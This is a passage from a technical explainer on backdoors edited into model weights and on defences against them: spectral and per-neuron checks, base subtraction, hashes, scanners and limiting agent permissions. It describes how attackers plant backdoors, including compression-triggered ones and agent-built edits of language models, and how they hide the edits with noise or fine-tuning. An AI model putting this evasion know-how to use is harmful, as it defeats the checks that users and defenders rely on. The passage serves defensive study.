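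An attacker could hide an outlier in the weight difference itself by adding noise to widen the bulk. Hiding a direction of strength 181s would take noise with about 2.8 times the standard deviation and eight times the energy. A defender might notice such a large update, and the noise could make the model less accurate.

### Published demonstrations

*Facial Misrecognition Systems* (Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir, 2023) gives an early example of direct weight editing, in an attack on facial recognition. The edited networks failed to match two photographs of a chosen celebrity 97% to 98% of the time, while accuracy on other people usually fell by less than 0.05%. The attack changes only the last layer, so an attacker could present the result as ordinary fine-tuning. The paper also describes a way to detect the edit and a variant that evades this detection.

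Eggen and colleagues built backdoors that follow existing directions in image classifiers. Across sixteen pairs of classes, the triggers moved an average of 93% of images from one class to the other. Overall accuracy changed little in most cases but fell by up to nine percentage points. The same triggers worked on 53% of images in clean models, without the weight edit. For four of the pairs, they worked on at least 88% of images in clean models, and the edit raised that rate by only 4 to 11 percentage points.

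Evans and Tanner built backdoors that activate only after low-rank compression, which saves memory by deleting a matrix's smallest singular values. In three classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the trigger sent about 10% of images to the attacker's class before compression, the rate expected by chance with ten classes. Removing the two smallest of the last layer's ten singular values raised this to between 96% and 98% and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. But in the language model Phi-2, the trigger already worked 46% of the time before compression and 86% afterwards, and accuracy fell from 84% to 78%.

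Their theory explains how such small singular values can matter. Let z be the input to the last layer, and let δ be a vector with +1 for the correct class, −1 for the runner-up and zeros elsewhere. Keeping only the k strongest terms of the matrix reduces the correct class's lead by

Σ σᵢ(δ · uᵢ)(vᵢ · z), summed over the deleted terms

The prediction flips when this sum exceeds the lead. Even a small σᵢ can be enough if z has a large component along vᵢ. A defender would miss this kind of weakness by searching only for large singular values, or by testing the original model when users will run a compressed one.

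Two studies from November 2026 show that direct editing also works on larger models. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026), which introduced Lazarus, reports success on three language models. On Qwen3.6-27B, the attack worked in 84% of triggered sessions and never activated in the trigger-free sessions that were checked. In *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026), AI agents edited models that interpret images. The backdoors succeeded 93% to 100% of the time in content moderation and 78% to 100% in reading text from images. Each attack cost less than $30 in agent fees.

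These demonstrations provide little evidence about how well a spectral test would work. Eggen and colleagues tested several other defences, but they argued against a Marchenko–Pastur test without running one. They argued that learned features can also exceed the noise limit, which is consistent with the outliers that Nishikawa and colleagues counted in clean networks. But this argument applies to a defender without a clean copy of the model. The edited matrix in their finished models also has only seven to ten rows, one per class, so it has too few singular values to form a bulk. A defender with a clean copy would find that only the edited layer differed.

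The compression experiments measured accuracy and attack success, not detection by singular values. Both November studies tested detection by AI agents that inspect the weights. These agents can compute many things besides singular values, so their detection rates do not show how useful singular values are.

### Subtracting a trusted base

Direct edits are much easier to find if the defender has the original weights. A Lazarus edit leaves a low-rank difference, with exact zeros outside the edited neurons. The smallest edit by Dabholkar and colleagues changed 0.0003% of the weights, which would be about 9,000 weights in a model with 3 billion. A benign fine-tune of a whole model is unlikely to leave so sparse a difference.

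An attacker could hide the edit by also fine-tuning the model, so that all the weights change. A simple check of each neuron may then be more sensitive than the singular values. In the 11,008-by-4,096 feed-forward matrix, each neuron has a vector of 4,096 weights. If the noise in each weight has standard deviation s, the change in a neuron's vector has an average length of about 64s, with a standard deviation of 0.7s. An edit of strength 24s to one neuron raises that length to 68s, about six standard deviations above average, while the highest of 11,008 clean neurons would typically be about four above. The edit would need a strength of 82s to produce an outlier singular value. Real fine-tuning changes some neurons more than others, so the advantage of checking each neuron would be smaller in practice.

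Subtraction relies on a correct, untampered base. The result is also harder to interpret for many of the models people download, which Zeng and colleagues note are often fine-tuned, merged from several models, or stored at lower precision. Subtracting one parent of a merged model leaves the other parents' contributions, and lowering precision changes weights throughout the model.

Without a clean copy, Zeng and colleagues' agent-built detector flagged 91.4% of edited models, with a false positive rate of 9.7%. If one model in a thousand on a hub had a backdoor, the detector would raise about 106 false alarms for every backdoor it found. Dabholkar and colleagues report that their agent flagged every backdoored model and no clean ones. But they attacked only five base models, and flagging none of five clean models would be compatible with a false positive rate of up to 45%.

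### Hashes and provenance records

A user who wants an exact copy of an official model can check the file's cryptographic hash instead of analysing its weights. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters even one bit. If the downloaded file's hash matches the one the developer published, nobody has made an edit of any rank or strength since the developer computed that hash.

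The hash check works only if the published hash is genuine and the original model was clean. An insider could edit the weights before the developer computes the hash. An attacker could also plant a backdoor through the training data, since the backdoors Zhang planted during pretraining survived clean fine-tuning. In either case, the official file would contain the backdoor and still pass the check.

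A fine-tuned model has a new hash, so its users also need a record of where it came from and who changed it. Zeng and colleagues recommend that model hubs show this record and any audit results before a download, and warn users that passing an audit does not guarantee safe behaviour. Users can learn from the record which files and people were involved, but not whether the publisher described the changes honestly.

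### Several tests at once

Combining tests helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose two tests each miss 30% of backdoors and wrongly flag 5% of clean models. If their errors are independent, both tests miss only 9% of backdoors, but at least one wrongly flags almost 10% of clean models.

An adaptive attacker undermines this calculation by looking for a backdoor that passes both tests. Two tests work best together when evading one makes the other harder to evade. For example, adding noise hides an outlier but makes the update larger, so a check on size complements a search for outliers. To keep the size normal as well, the attacker would have to weaken the backdoor or spread it over more layers.

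A scanner that Microsoft published in February 2026 looks instead for signs that a language model has memorised poisoned training examples and for unusual patterns in its attention layers. According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*, it found 36 of 41 backdoors that produce a fixed output and flagged none of 13 clean models. Zero false positives in 13 models is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 21%. The scanner may be less effective against direct edits to the weights, which can add a backdoor without giving the model any poisoned examples to memorise.

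### Protection without detection

A defender could skip detection and try to remove a backdoor from every model. Eggen and colleagues tried three ways of doing this on their backdoored classifiers, stopping each before accuracy fell by more than about 5%. The trigger's average success rate fell from 93% to 88% after pruning, which removes some of the network's units, to 83% after adding noise to the weights, and to 82% after limiting the size of the largest weights. Restoring the original weights would still have left the success rate at 53%, because the triggers also fooled the clean models. All three methods assume that the backdoor is easier to damage than the model's useful abilities, which is unlikely if both use the same directions.

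Another approach changes the model's inputs instead of the model itself. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that this can remove backdoors for certain kinds of task, even if nobody can detect them. The simplest version applies when the correct answer f satisfies f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for every r. To find the answer for x, the defender picks r at random, runs the model on x + r and r separately, and subtracts the second output from the first.

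Suppose the input values wrap around like the hours on a clock and every r is equally likely. Then x + r is random too, so a trigger in x never reaches the model intact. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, each subtraction gives a wrong answer at most 2% of the time, and a majority vote over many choices of r is almost always right. This defence doesn't require access to the weights, but it assumes the correct answers follow a known rule and the model is right on most random inputs. No such rule is known for what a language model should write next.

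For AI agents, the most practical protection may be to limit what a triggered backdoor can do. Zeng and colleagues point out that a short command can download and run a much longer program, so the damage depends on the agent's permissions rather than on the number of edited neurons. They advise keeping passwords, sensitive files and production systems out of the agent's reach unless it needs them, and logging its commands and network connections. Microsoft's guidance, as Pogorelec reports it, also recommends running code in isolated environments, restricting outgoing network traffic and requiring human approval for high-impact actions.

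These measures work even if no one can find the backdoor in the weights, but only when the harm involves an action someone can block. They would not help if a backdoored moderation model rated a dangerous image as safe, because the model has to be allowed to rate images to do its job.
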